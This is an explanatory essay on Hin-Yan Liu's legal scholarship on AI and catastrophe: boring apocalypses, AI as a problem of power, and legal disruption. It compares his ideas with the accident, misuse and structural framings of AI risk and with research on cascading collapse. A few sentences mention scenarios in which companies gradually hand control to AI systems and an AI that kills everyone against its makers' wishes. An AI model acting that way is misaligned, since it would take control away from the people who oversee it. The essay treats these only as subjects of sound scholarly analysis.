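# Hin-Yan Liu's place in the literature on structural and systemic AI risk

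## What do "boring apocalypses", "AI power structures" and "legal disruption" mean?

Hin-Yan Liu is a legal scholar who writes mostly about the governance of AI and global catastrophes. He has been an associate professor at the University of Copenhagen since 2015. In *Hin-Yan Liu*, a university profile from October 2024, he describes his work as a search for systemic failures, in which he looks at how laws and policies will go wrong once several problems interact.

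Structural and systemic accounts of AI risk start with the institutions, incentives and connections around a machine, whereas research on the dangers of AI often starts with a machine that malfunctions or a person who abuses one. Three of Liu's ideas bear on these accounts. A "boring apocalypse" is the ruin of humanity through slow, indirect or mundane failures, without one spectacular cause. "AI power structure" is his name for the view that the core problems of AI are changes in who holds power over whom. "Legal disruption" happens when a technology or a social change unsettles the foundations of law, so that lawyers cannot treat it as a routine question.

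Only one of these ideas, "AI power structures", comes from Liu alone, in *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). "Boring apocalypses" comes from *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), in which Liu, Lauta and Matthijs Maas developed an argument they had brought to a Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk in 2016. "Legal disruption" comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2020), which Liu and Maas wrote with four colleagues. The three legal responses at the centre of its model come from an earlier article by Maas, *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019). Maas was then a doctoral fellow in the research group that Liu coordinates.

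### Boring apocalypses

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in the reprinted *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, mostly accept this as a description of what humanity should avoid. But they object that much of the field has looked for single events large enough to cause such an outcome quickly, such as a nuclear war, a supervolcano or a hostile superintelligence. They call such an event an existential hazard, and argue that it is sufficient but not necessary for an existential outcome, because smaller failures could combine over a longer time and have the same result.

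If that is right, closing one route may do little to reduce the total risk. A government that pays for faster vaccine production has dealt with one route, but may then believe it is safe. Liu and colleagues worry that a simple technical fix can even do harm, because it gives politicians something visible to do instead of slower and costlier reform. In their view, preventing a nuclear war would achieve little if social strife or ecosystem collapse destroyed humanity some decades later.

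To describe the other routes they borrow a formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is the external source of harm. A vulnerability is a weakness within human systems (social, political, economic or legal) that makes them more likely to succumb to the hazard. Exposure is the set of points at which the hazard can reach the vulnerability. An earthquake, for example, endangers a city only if the city stands in an earthquake zone (exposure) and its buildings or institutions would fail under shaking of that strength (vulnerability).

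Any of the three terms (hazard, vulnerability or exposure) can be existential. The field usually focuses on existential hazards, and for a few hazards that is the right approach. If a physics experiment made this part of space uninhabitable, for example, no amount of good government would help. In the boring cases, the vulnerability or exposure is existential, and the hazard can be quite ordinary, perhaps a series of small events that nobody notices. Liu and colleagues are explicit that a weakness still needs some outside trigger to become a catastrophe.

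They then sort vulnerabilities into four classes. Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human in this universe. Passive ones exist because people failed to act, active ones because people acted carelessly, and intentional ones because somebody wants them. The last three correspond to the legal concepts of omission, negligence and intention. The passive and active classes divide further into built weaknesses (in technology and infrastructure), institutional ones (failures of top-down direction) and cultural ones (bottom-up social habits).

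| Class | Legal concept | Subdivision | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ontological | None | None | Human bodies need food, water and air almost without pause |
| Passive | Omission | Built | No warning system for supervolcanoes |
| Passive | Omission | Institutional | Too little public money for foods that could carry people through a volcanic winter |
| Passive | Omission | Cultural | A public that dismisses disaster scenarios as film plots |
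| Active | Negligence | Built | Centralised, uniform electricity grids that a solar flare could disable |
| Active | Negligence | Institutional | Bureaucratic interests that block coordination on known risks |
| Active | Negligence | Cultural | Distrust of the authorities that undermines disaster response |
| Intentional | Intention | None | Nuclear missiles ready for launch on the word of fallible warning systems |

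Exposure is classified in a parallel way, except that the middle categories separate exposure of society from exposure of nature. New Orleans is the example of exposure that people knowingly accept, because the US government spent billions rebuilding it after Hurricane Katrina despite knowing it would remain unsafe. Liu and colleagues don't blame the residents, since people have good reasons of culture, history and livelihood to stay in dangerous places. They argue that societies often make such decisions on grounds other than survival.

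The classes are useful for finding where law can help. Law can do nothing about the laws of physics, but it can do progressively more about the classes further down the table. The scheme is less reliable for sorting things, because AI appears as a hazard in one passage, as an intentional vulnerability in another (in the form of misaligned, "apocalyptic" AI) and as an indirect exposure in a third. The line between active and passive institutional failure is also thin, as the article concedes. The taxonomy probably works best as a checklist of places to look.

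AI also provides one of the article's better examples, and none of the harms involved require superintelligence. Governments might use AI surveillance to catch someone who is engineering a pandemic, but the same tools could help a totalitarian regime identify exactly whom to repress, or reveal the hidden nuclear forces on which deterrence depends. Milder effects, such as propaganda, constant cyberattacks and unemployment from automation, might also leave publics so distrustful and diplomacy so weak that states could no longer cooperate against any large risk, from AI or otherwise.

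The evidence that humanity could end this way comes largely from histories of collapse, which differ on how collapse happens. Jared Diamond describes slow declines that emerge from complex interactions, whereas Niall Ferguson thinks civilisations can look stable for a long time and then fall quickly after a slight disturbance. The argument is compatible with either account, since both allow a small trigger. It is harder to get from the fall of a civilisation to an existential outcome, because past collapses ended particular societies but not humanity. Liu and colleagues reply that formerly separate civilisations have now merged, so a once-local failure could become global. That is plausible, but a global collapse would also have to be permanent to meet Bostrom's definition, and they don't estimate how likely that is.

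### The formula with numbers in it

In a note, Liu and colleagues caution that the formula expresses a relationship between variables and is not a valid equation. Invented numbers can still illustrate its logic. Suppose that "hazard" means the chance of a shock in a given year, "exposure" the chance that the shock reaches a weak point, and "vulnerability" the chance that a shock reaching the weak point leads to an existential outcome.

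| Path (all numbers invented) | Hazard per year | Exposure | Vulnerability | Risk per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor shock | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| Extreme hazard | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

The total is about 0.00006 a year, and most of it comes from the minor shock. Halving the extreme hazard would cut the total by about 8%, while halving the vulnerability to the minor shock would cut it by about 42%. On these numbers, a government should start with the minor shock, which is the "boring" problem.

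If the vulnerability to the minor shock is 0.00001 instead of 0.001, the minor path contributes only 0.0000005 a year and the ranking reverses. Halving the extreme hazard then cuts the total by about 48%, while halving the vulnerability cuts it by about 2%. The two paths are equal when the vulnerability is 0.0002. Nobody knows whether the real value is higher or lower than that, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure a probability so small. So the formula shows that boring paths to catastrophe are possible and could matter more than the spectacular ones, but not that they do.

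Another problem is that a simple product treats each shock as a separate event. The article is mainly about failures that interact and accumulate, for example when one crisis leaves a society weaker for the next. Vulnerability would then rise after each shock, which a single multiplication leaves out.

### AI as a problem of power

In his own 2018 article, *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence*, Liu argues that AI creates a two-pronged challenge by introducing a different type of power relationship while weakening the procedures and institutions that people use to resist imbalances of power.

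For the first prong, he adapts the work of the political and social theorist Steven Lukes, whose book *Power: A Radical View* (1974) distinguished three dimensions of power. The owners of a factory that pollutes a town, for example, could use the first and most visible dimension by winning a council vote on a clean-air rule. They could use the second by keeping the rule off the agenda, and the third by shaping what the townspeople believe and want, so that nobody thinks of asking for clean air. The third is the hardest to detect because there is no open conflict to observe.

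Liu also has three levels, which he says correspond roughly to Lukes's. At the first, AI displaces everyday decisions and so exercises power over individuals or groups. The second concerns the direction in which a society develops, and with it human rights, values and aspirations. The third consists of existential threats to humanity. The first level is close to Lukes's first dimension, since both concern particular decisions. The third fits less well, because Lukes's third dimension concerns people who come to accept their own subordination, and extinction is not obviously a case of that. The scheme does place a routine automated decision and the end of humanity on one scale, whereas most writers treat them as separate subjects.

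The second prong concerns resistance. Liu argues that AI tends to make people feel inferior and to erode the means of checking power. He adds that this exposes shortcomings in existing systems that had stayed hidden because nothing had tested them in this way.

This is why he regards the novelty of AI as a distraction, a "technological dazzle" that stops people from seeing the problems clearly. Suppose a benefits office replaces its caseworkers with a scoring program. A dazzled regulator will ask how the program works and whether it needs a special statute. On Liu's view, the better questions are who now decides and whether a claimant can still challenge the decision, and these apply equally to software in a bank or a police force. He expects that treating AI's core challenges as problems of power would unify responses that have so far diverged. But this approach could presumably hide differences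 in what causes the harm. A claimant can be equally powerless whether a program gives bad scores because of a coding error or because the office wants to save money, yet the two problems need different repairs.

### Legal disruption

Courts and legislation are among the main checks on power, so AI's effects on them matter. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2022), a notice from HKU's Law and Technology Centre for a talk by Liu in Hong Kong, describes his approach as treating law as a part of society that adapts to change like any other. He has since planned a book on the subject, and Carlsbergfondet's *Why Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) records a grant of DKK 846,891 for it.

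Deepfakes, which are lifelike but fake recordings made with AI, are one example. They emerged in 2017. In the summer of 2019 Virginia banned their use for pornography without the subject's consent, and California and China followed with their own bans that autumn. Liu and colleagues compare this style of regulation to whack-a-mole, because lawmakers respond to each problem as it appears. The early laws focused more on fake video than on fake text, though text might be more useful for political propaganda. Technical fixes did not last. The first detectors looked for people who never blinked or whose teeth looked wrong, but new techniques corrected both faults within months. A deeper problem went largely unaddressed. Once everyone knows that fakes exist, people may stop trusting real recordings, and a politician caught on camera can say that the video is fake.

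Liu and colleagues call a use of AI legally disruptive only if it displaces core legal presumptions, subverts legal principles or systematically distorts how the legal system functions. Not every new technology does this. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses observed, for example, that traffic rules also apply to cars with electric windows, and that nobody needs courts to clarify this. In an older debate about robots, Ryan Calo looked for the essential qualities that make them legally interesting, and Jack Balkin replied that lawyers should ask which features of social life a technology makes newly prominent. Liu and colleagues mostly follow Balkin, but they argue that he understates how far a technology can create new problems as well as reveal old ones, and that he offers no way to rank problems by severity.

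The model has two stages. The first begins with affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the possibilities for action that an environment offers an animal. A technology disturbs the law when it gives people new possibilities for action and people act on them. Three obstacles can prevent this, a distinction the paper adapts from the psychologist Vlad Glăveanu. Nobody may have invented the means, nobody may have noticed the possibility, or social norms may stop people from acting on a possibility they know about. For deepfakes, the technique of 2017 removed the first obstacle. The second was removed, for one particular use, when people realised that the mere existence of fakes would let them disown genuine recordings. The third is removed when somebody tries this in court.

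Each of these steps can produce what the paper calls a disruptive moment, when people within the legal system see that existing rules do not fit a problem created by the new behaviour. One invention can therefore disturb the law several times, years apart, and the later disturbances may have no obvious connection with the original technology. No test identifies such a moment as it happens, which is the idea's weak point. Liu and colleagues admit that the moment will never be precisely definable and may turn out to be a slow build-up of strain.

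The second stage is the response, which can take three forms, sometimes all at once.

**Legal development** keeps the existing legal order but adjusts it. Lawmakers or judges may need to fill a gap, settle an uncertainty, correct the scope of a rule or replace an obsolete rule. Deepfakes create at least the last two needs. A privacy statute may be too narrow to cover a fabricated video that incriminates someone. If forged recordings undermine evidence in courts and human rights investigations, some existing laws could become too expensive to enforce, which the paper counts as a form of obsolescence.

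**Legal displacement** changes the tools the authorities use to regulate. The milder form is automation, in which software applies existing rules, as when cameras and facial recognition identify drivers who break traffic law. The stronger form is replacement, in which the authorities design an environment where people cannot do the unwanted thing, or cannot even see it as an option. For example, a program that flagged unlawful deepfakes for a prosecutor would be automation, while a video platform that refused every synthetic clip would be closer to replacement. An artist whose lawful clip was refused might have no rule to dispute and no judge to hear the dispute. Liu and colleagues cite Liu's earlier article when they discuss the move from rules to technological control, for the point that legal procedures for checking power lose force.

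**Legal destruction** is the sustained failure of regulation. In the milder form, erosion, everyone can see that a law needs to change, but practical or political obstacles prevent it. Cyberweapons are the paper's main example, because it is hard to prove who launched an attack and states cannot agree on a treaty. In the more severe form, decline, a technology helps people evade or defy law in general. Deepfakes might contribute by helping groups outside government contest the state's authority over what is true. The paper treats this as speculative and notes that new technologies in many areas seem to strengthen state power and surveillance more than they weaken them.

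The model does not predict which response will follow in a given case, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. Maas had been more definite about the narrower subject of international law in *International Law Does Not Compute*. He judged that international law could in principle absorb many of the challenges from AI through development, and that automated international law was unlikely. But in practice he expected AI to be destructive in key areas, because the legal gaps would be hard to patch and new strategic capabilities would give powerful states less reason to comply.

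In footnote 59, the disruption paper connects this model with the boring apocalypses. It suggests that AI may be merely a hazard, and that the legal order's vulnerabilities and exposure determine whether it succumbs to the shock. The footnote cites the 2018 article for this distinction. For deepfakes, the hazard would be the forged video, the vulnerability would be the courts' habit of trusting recordings, and the exposure would be all the cases that depend on a recording.

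## How do these ideas compare with the division of AI risk into accidents, misuse and structure?

By early 2019, people who worked on AI policy usually divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Accident risks come from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse risks come from people who use AI unethically, for example to run a phishing campaign with faked voices. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both accounts focus mainly on the last step of a causal chain, the system that failed or the person who abused it. Policy then tends to target the same step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on obviously dangerous technology or punishment for the culprit.

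Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks further back along the causal chain at people's environment and incentives. Their historical example is the railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. But the trains could have contributed to the war while running as intended and without anyone misusing them, so neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes their role.

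The structural perspective covers how AI changes the situations in which people make decisions. If AI helps attackers more than defenders in cyberspace, for example, states that only want to protect themselves may feel they have to break into each other's networks first. The perspective also covers how existing situations affect decisions about AI. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious accident risk. He still thought the United States would adopt them if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from fighting at machine speed.

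One can test whether structure matters in a given case by asking how the risk would change if a single agent behaved differently. Accident and misuse accounts imply that a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would reduce the risk significantly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the risk would stay about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

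For example, suppose ten companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If one company becomes perfectly safe, the chance only falls to about 37%, and it may not fall at all if customers move to a less careful rival. A rule that halves the risk at all ten companies lowers the chance to about 22%. With only two companies, however, making one perfectly safe would cut the chance from about 10% to 5%. The importance of each agent's conduct is therefore a matter of degree, and it is greater when there are fewer agents.

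### Nuclear deterrence

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear war. A state can deter a nuclear attack if its enemy believes that enough weapons would survive to strike back. The weapons survive partly because they are hard to find, and AI could make them easier to find by analysing much more sensor data. A government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its motives are defensive. The resulting war might not involve AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

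Liu and colleagues made much the same point about AI surveillance in 2018, in a single sentence of their article on boring apocalypses. Their note to that sentence cites work from 2016 and 2017 on unmanned systems that hunt submarines and on the future of nuclear deterrence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also attribute the idea to other analysts. Both teams probably took the example from the same debate among nuclear strategists, so the overlap is not good evidence that either borrowed from the other.

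The structural account explains why a government that prefers peace might still escalate, while Liu and colleagues help to explain why there was already a weakness for AI to make worse. They class some nuclear risks as intentional because, in their view, states keep some danger in the system on purpose. They quote the theorist Kenneth Boulding, who observed that nuclear weapons would deter nobody if the probability of their going off were zero.

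Liu's work has a documented link to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, but the link dates from after his 2018 articles. In footnote 19 of their 2020 paper on legal disruption, Liu and colleagues refer readers to Zwetsloot and Dafoe on the structural effects of AI, and on how similar these risks are in military systems and self-driving cars. The same footnote cites Liu's 2018 article on structural discrimination by autonomous vehicles, so he was already using the word "structural". Footnote 101 cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe again, where the paper discusses the "structural strategic pressures" that autonomous weapons create merely by appearing. The access date in footnote 19 is 12 February 2019, the day after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article came out, so one of the team seems to have read it almost immediately.

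Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not name Liu in their text or acknowledgements. But their article has no footnotes or reference list, so the omission is only weak evidence that they did not know his work.

### The Uber crash

In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make it a straightforward accident. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects.

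In Liu's terms, the hazard would be a car that fails to stop by itself, the vulnerability would be the disabled brake, and the exposure would be the public road on which Uber tested the car. This analysis leads quickly to a repair, since a regulator could require every test car to have a working emergency brake. It is less useful for explaining why the engineers switched the brake off. If the career and market pressures remain, the next team may comply with the brake rule but skimp on some other safeguard to save time.

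The structural account explains those pressures but is less specific about where they will cause harm. Other companies were presumably under competitive pressure too, and an inspector who knew only that would have no particular reason to check the brakes. The crash is also an awkward case for the one-agent question, because the victim would probably have lived if the engineers had left the brake on, so the conduct of a few people mattered a great deal. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more or better engineers might have helped. Structure seems more useful for predicting more crashes like this one than for explaining why this one happened.

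### Fault without a culprit

The deeper difference is that Liu's classes of vulnerability borrow from omission, negligence and intention, the concepts of fault that lawyers use to judge how somebody behaved. If the structural perspective applies where better behaviour by any one agent would change little, a scheme built on fault seems unsuited to those cases.

One reply is that much of what Liu and colleagues put into these classes is collective. Their institutional vulnerabilities include perverse incentives that lock a civilisation into "inadequate equilibria", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for bad situations that nobody can fix alone. They also mention "Moloch" traps, a name from a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which competition pushes everyone towards a result that few of them want. Staple crops are one of their examples. A farmer who plants the same successful variety as everyone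 else may be acting sensibly, but when all farmers do this, the world's food supply is vulnerable to a single engineered disease. It would be just as vulnerable if one farmer planted something else, which makes this a structural risk by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's standard.

The reply works for the examples but less well for the legal labels. Liu and colleagues classify the crops under negligence, yet it is hard to identify any farmer who was negligent. One could call governments negligent because they saw the danger and didn't pay for more variety. This makes sense within a country, where a legislature can change the rules for everyone, but less sense between countries, because no authority above them has the duty or the power to act. So Liu's scheme can include structural risks, but the idea of fault doesn't add much to the analysis of them.

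### Incentives and power

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structure" mainly to mean the environment and incentives that people face. Liu's work on power focuses more on who makes decisions and who can challenge them. In the Uber case, someone who studies incentives would ask what the engineers gained by disabling the brake and whether legal liability could change that. Someone who studies power would also notice that the people on the road bore the risk and had no say in it.

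The avalanche comparison doesn't distinguish between people who can change the slope and people who are only standing on it. The chief executive had far more influence over the pressure at Uber than a junior engineer did. But he was also responding to the market, so an account focused only on the most powerful person would be incomplete too.

Two recent articles develop the idea of AI as power further than Liu did, and neither cites him. Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI is becoming a form of power that the law cannot classify. An autonomous AI agent is not a legal person and does not respond to the threat of punishment, so he calls its actions "a-legal", neither legal nor illegal. By contrast, when a company copies text from the internet to train a model, the company and the copyright holders disagree about whether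 this is legal, but they agree that the law has an answer. Veitch expects democracies to fail to control this power because they already leave economic power largely unchecked, and authoritarian states to fail because software cannot be frightened or made loyal.

In Liu's model of legal disruption, this would be an extreme form of legal destruction. Veitch leaves almost no room for legal development, because he thinks adequate reform would have to abandon the property rights and other elements of law that support capitalism. His view seems too strong. He compares applying the law to AI with reading a criminal statute to a horse, but courts can hold the horse's owner responsible, and they could likewise hold the company that runs an AI agent responsible. His best reply is probably to point to agents that run on decentralised blockchain networks, which can shield their operations from governments,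 but many AI systems have an identifiable company behind them.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, are more hopeful about institutions. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. A system qualifies if other actors have to organise their behaviour around it, if they treat its outputs as decisions and if they cannot easily bypass or override it. They define this actor by how it functions, without attributing consciousness or personhood to it. They map five forms of power across the four actors: economic power, control of information, control of narratives, recognised authority and physical force. They propose checks and balances, modelled on American federalism, to stop any of the four from dominating.

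One case that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues discuss is close to Liu's concerns. A fraud-detection program at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims, and claimants had no meaningful way to contest the result because the staff relied on the program too. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also cite Lukes, whose theory of power Liu adapted, which may explain some of the resemblance.

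But their cases don't fit their definition very well. Public criticism forced the department to pause parts of the program, the British government abandoned an algorithm that had graded school-leavers in 2020, and Amazon scrapped a biased recruiting tool. All three organisations could override the system once they wanted to, although Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that the logic of the welfare program remains embedded in the department's work. Calling such a program an actor may also help the organisation that chose it avoid blame, whereas asking who now decides, as Liu does, leads back to that organisation.

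### What to do about it

Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend collective norms and institutions, because a risk that comes from the behaviour of many agents at once has to be addressed by changing their behaviour together. Within a country, regulators and courts can impose safety rules and liability on every company, and the biggest obstacle tends to be that regulators lack money and expertise. Coordination between countries is harder, because governments have to agree on what the problem is and which behaviour is unacceptable, and they need the technical means to monitor each other and the political means to punish violations. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, show that rivals sometimes manage this. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also want more historians and social scientists in AI policy, since many of them study how bad outcomes come about without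 anyone intending them.

Liu and colleagues place more emphasis on adaptation, making society better able to withstand a shock while others try to prevent it. In the nuclear case, an arms-control agreement on surveillance would be a collective norm. Taking missiles off launch-on-warning would be closer to adaptation, because it would give a frightened government more time even if the agreement failed. They also warn that trying to remove one vulnerability may create another, as when a medical treatment makes the patient ill.

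Before any of this, somebody has to notice the problem. Liu and Maas (2021), in *Solving for X?*, argue that AI governance has concentrated on clear problems that people have already defined, and that it also needs "problem-finding". They distinguish four levels of governance:

| Level | Orientation | What it could mean for deepfakes (invented example) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: business as usual | Problem-solving | Prosecute a faked video under existing fraud law |
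| 1: governance puzzle-solving | Problem-solving | Write a new law against harmful fakes |
| 2: finding disruptors of governance | Problem-finding | Ask what courts will do when no recording is reliable |
| 3: charting long-term trajectories | Problem-finding | Ask how a society changes when its members share no trusted evidence |

Liu and Maas think that problem-solving is necessary but insufficient, so their proposal is compatible with collective norms. It could help with the first condition for a norm, a common definition of the problem. But problem-finding is less useful where everyone already knows what is wrong. States in an arms race may understand their situation well and still lack the trust or the means of enforcement to leave it. A search for unrecognised problems also has no obvious point at which to stop and act.

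### Is "structural risk" a category?

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structural risk is first of all a perspective that one can take on any risk. As the term spread, some people had begun to treat it as a third category next to accidents and misuse. If it is a perspective, one can ask how important incentives are as a cause of a particular risk and how much changing them would reduce it, but it makes little sense to ask what share of the existential risk from AI is structural.

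They still find it useful to distinguish AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, from risks outside AI that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse, except for a few cases, including stories in which competent, well-meaning companies gradually hand control to AI systems to avoid falling behind. Clarke later became more doubtful, commenting under the post that the terminology mostly added unnecessary abstraction and that the point worth keeping was that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through all three.

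The older categories have critics as well. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He objects that "accident" makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable, and that "misuse" suggests someone who wants to destroy the world. Almost nobody wants that, but many people will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit.

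Rohin Shah replied that "accident" often does assign blame, as it did for Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, and that "structural" sounds more like an excuse because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, wanted to keep some word to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes from one whose makers wanted this. Krueger can probably accept that, because he mainly objects to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only options.

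This dispute makes Liu's use of legal fault look better than it did above. Krueger illustrated his post with a slide on legal notions of culpability, and a comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post recommends a similar scale. That scale runs from intent, through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one) and negligence (a chance that somebody should have known about), to a true accident. Liu and colleagues' three legal concepts are a coarser version of it. Such a scale covers the cases between accident and misuse, and it allows people to be blamed for harm that also has structural causes. For example, the Uber engineers were arguably reckless, and the pressure on them explains their decision but doesn't excuse it.

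Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, nevertheless sorts structural risks into three groups. In "antecedent structural causes", existing conditions make AI more dangerous, as when the norms of open-source software spread powerful models to people who then remove the safeguards. In "antecedent AI system causes", AI changes the conditions, and nuclear deterrence is again an example. "Deleterious feedback loops" combine the two. For example, China's policy of removing barriers between civilian and military research increased American distrust, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, and China then sped up its own chip production, which intensified the race.

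Kilian also names trust, power and incentives as the drivers of structural risk, and traces each from individuals up to the whole world. This brings Liu's main concern and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's into one framework. The loops are a useful addition because they show how a small initial change can grow.

The scheme is loose as a classification, though. Kilian says that all structural risks involve feedback loops, so the third group has no clear boundary, and the use of AI to design a biological weapon counts as structural although it is also clearly misuse. Kilian concedes that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective. The drivers have the same problem. Kilian uses a company that skips safety standards under market pressure as an example of trust, where most readers would expect incentives. The labels would have to be more precise to support the index of structural risk and the computer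 simulations that Kilian wants to build on them.

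## How do they compare with research on systemic, cascading and gradual catastrophe?

Researchers who study global catastrophes of every kind have also tried to break disasters into parts. Avin, Wintle and colleagues, mostly at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), proposed a scheme with three components in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018). CSER also hosted the conference where Liu, Lauta and Maas first presented their argument.

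A system is "critical" if disturbing it beyond some limit could seriously reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems range from the physical conditions for life, through cells and ecosystems, to food supply and public utilities. A "global spread mechanism" carries a failure around the world, for example through the atmosphere, air travel or a self-copying computer worm. A "prevention or mitigation failure" is the reason nobody stopped the disaster. A large asteroid could involve all three if people lack the technology to deflect it, its impact spreads dust through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight ruins the food system.

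Liu and colleagues cite this article and call its scheme elegant, but they leave a comparison with their own out of scope. A rough match looks like this:

| Avin's component | Nearest term in Liu's formula | Asteroid example | Where the match fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical system | Vulnerability | Food system that needs sunlight | The system is the thing that breaks, while a vulnerability is the weakness that lets it break |
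| Spread mechanism | Exposure | Dust in the atmosphere | Exposure can be purely local, while a spread mechanism makes a local failure global |
| Prevention or mitigation failure | Vulnerability again | No means of deflection | Liu and colleagues list the lack of an asteroid defence as a passive vulnerability |
| None | Hazard | The asteroid | For Avin and colleagues, the hazard is the name of the scenario and not a component of it |

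So the two sets of three don't correspond. Liu and colleagues need a separate term for the hazard because they want to argue that it can be minor. Avin and colleagues mostly begin with something large, such as a super-eruption or a nuclear war, and ask what it would destroy and how the damage would spread. Their spread mechanisms supply a stage missing from Liu's formula, in which a small failure becomes a big one.

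Avin and colleagues' scheme is also better for finding measures that would help with several disasters. Asteroids, super-eruptions and nuclear wars could all block sunlight, so food production that needs little sunlight would help with all three. They add that this doesn't by itself make it a priority, because cost and probability matter too. But they mapped their scenarios only against critical systems and spread mechanisms, leaving out failures of prevention because these divide each scenario too finely. For example, a pandemic that starts because a government underfunded the monitoring of animal diseases needs a different policy from one that starts with a laboratory accident. Liu's classes of omission and negligence are meant for such differences.

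### What Covid-19 could test

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2020), in *Apocalypse Now?*, used the pandemic to test and refine their model. The task was more modest than in 2018, since they applied the model to how hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures combine to cause or worsen one particular disaster. They also asked why international law and institutions had fallen short, and what this implies about how institutions would cope with an existential risk.

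Seddighi (2020) applies the same formula to Covid-19 in *COVID-19 as a Natural Disaster*, citing a study of New York City in which the share of negative tests rose from 38% in the poorest postcodes to 65% in the richest. Everyone faced the same virus, so the gap suggests that exposure and vulnerability mattered a lot. But the figures also depend on who got tested. If people in poor districts could get a test only when they were very ill, fewer of their tests would come back negative. Seddighi also cites an estimate that each percentage point off the world economy pushes more than 10 million people into poverty, which would leave them more vulnerable to the next shock.

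Covid-19 therefore supports the claim that ordinary weaknesses can magnify a hazard, but it provides much less support for the claim that they can make it existential. In its *COVID-19 project update* (2020), CSER judged that the pandemic was not a risk on the scale of extinction or the collapse of civilisation, although it exposed a lack of preparation for such risks.

Testing the model on an event that has already happened is also a problem, since one can describe almost any loss afterwards as a vulnerability or an exposure. A harder test would be to predict which countries would suffer most and then check. In *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* (GCR is global catastrophic risk), Rietveld, Hobson and colleagues (2024) propose instead to identify the decisions that significantly changed the course of the pandemic, and then ask whether the lessons apply to climate change, biodiversity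 loss and new technologies.

### Is collapse a path to extinction?

Even a disaster much worse than Covid-19 might not be existential. The western Roman Empire fell and the Maya abandoned many of their cities, but humanity survived and later grew richer. Judging by these cases, people seem to recover from slow declines.

Liu and colleagues reply that civilisations are no longer separate, partly because they share infrastructure such as the internet and energy markets, whose collapse could set off cascades everywhere. Small events can have distant effects. In March 2021, one container ship blocked the Suez Canal for six days and held up billions of dollars' worth of trade. But trade soon recovered, and connections also protect people, because a country with a failed harvest can import food. Merging societies probably makes small failures less dangerous and very large ones more dangerous.

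Even a global collapse would be existential only if it were permanent, and the evidence about recovery is thin. In an essay published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, the author notes that there is essentially no precedent for an event that kills a substantial fraction of the world's population, and that nobody understands well how civilisations progress. The author thinks an extreme catastrophe could damage the culture and institutions that scientific and social progress require. The Black Death, a partial precedent, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people. Europe recovered, but medieval farmers did not depend on factory-made fertiliser or spare parts from another continent, as many farmers do now.

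Survivors of a modern collapse would have some advantages, including books, scrap metal, improved crops and the knowledge that industry is possible. But earlier generations have burned much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach, and small, scattered populations can die out from bad luck. It is hard to say whether the advantages would outweigh these problems.

A more complete path to extinction would involve a second disaster. Liu and colleagues' list of built vulnerabilities includes spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, a form of geoengineering that could backfire badly if interrupted. They cite work by Seth Baum and colleagues on a "double catastrophe", in which the collapse of society stops the spraying and the survivors face very fast warming with few resources. A collapse that people could otherwise survive might then lead to extinction. But this path relies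 on a large hazard at the second step, so it fits the idea of a "boring apocalypse" less well.

### Two routes that are specific to AI

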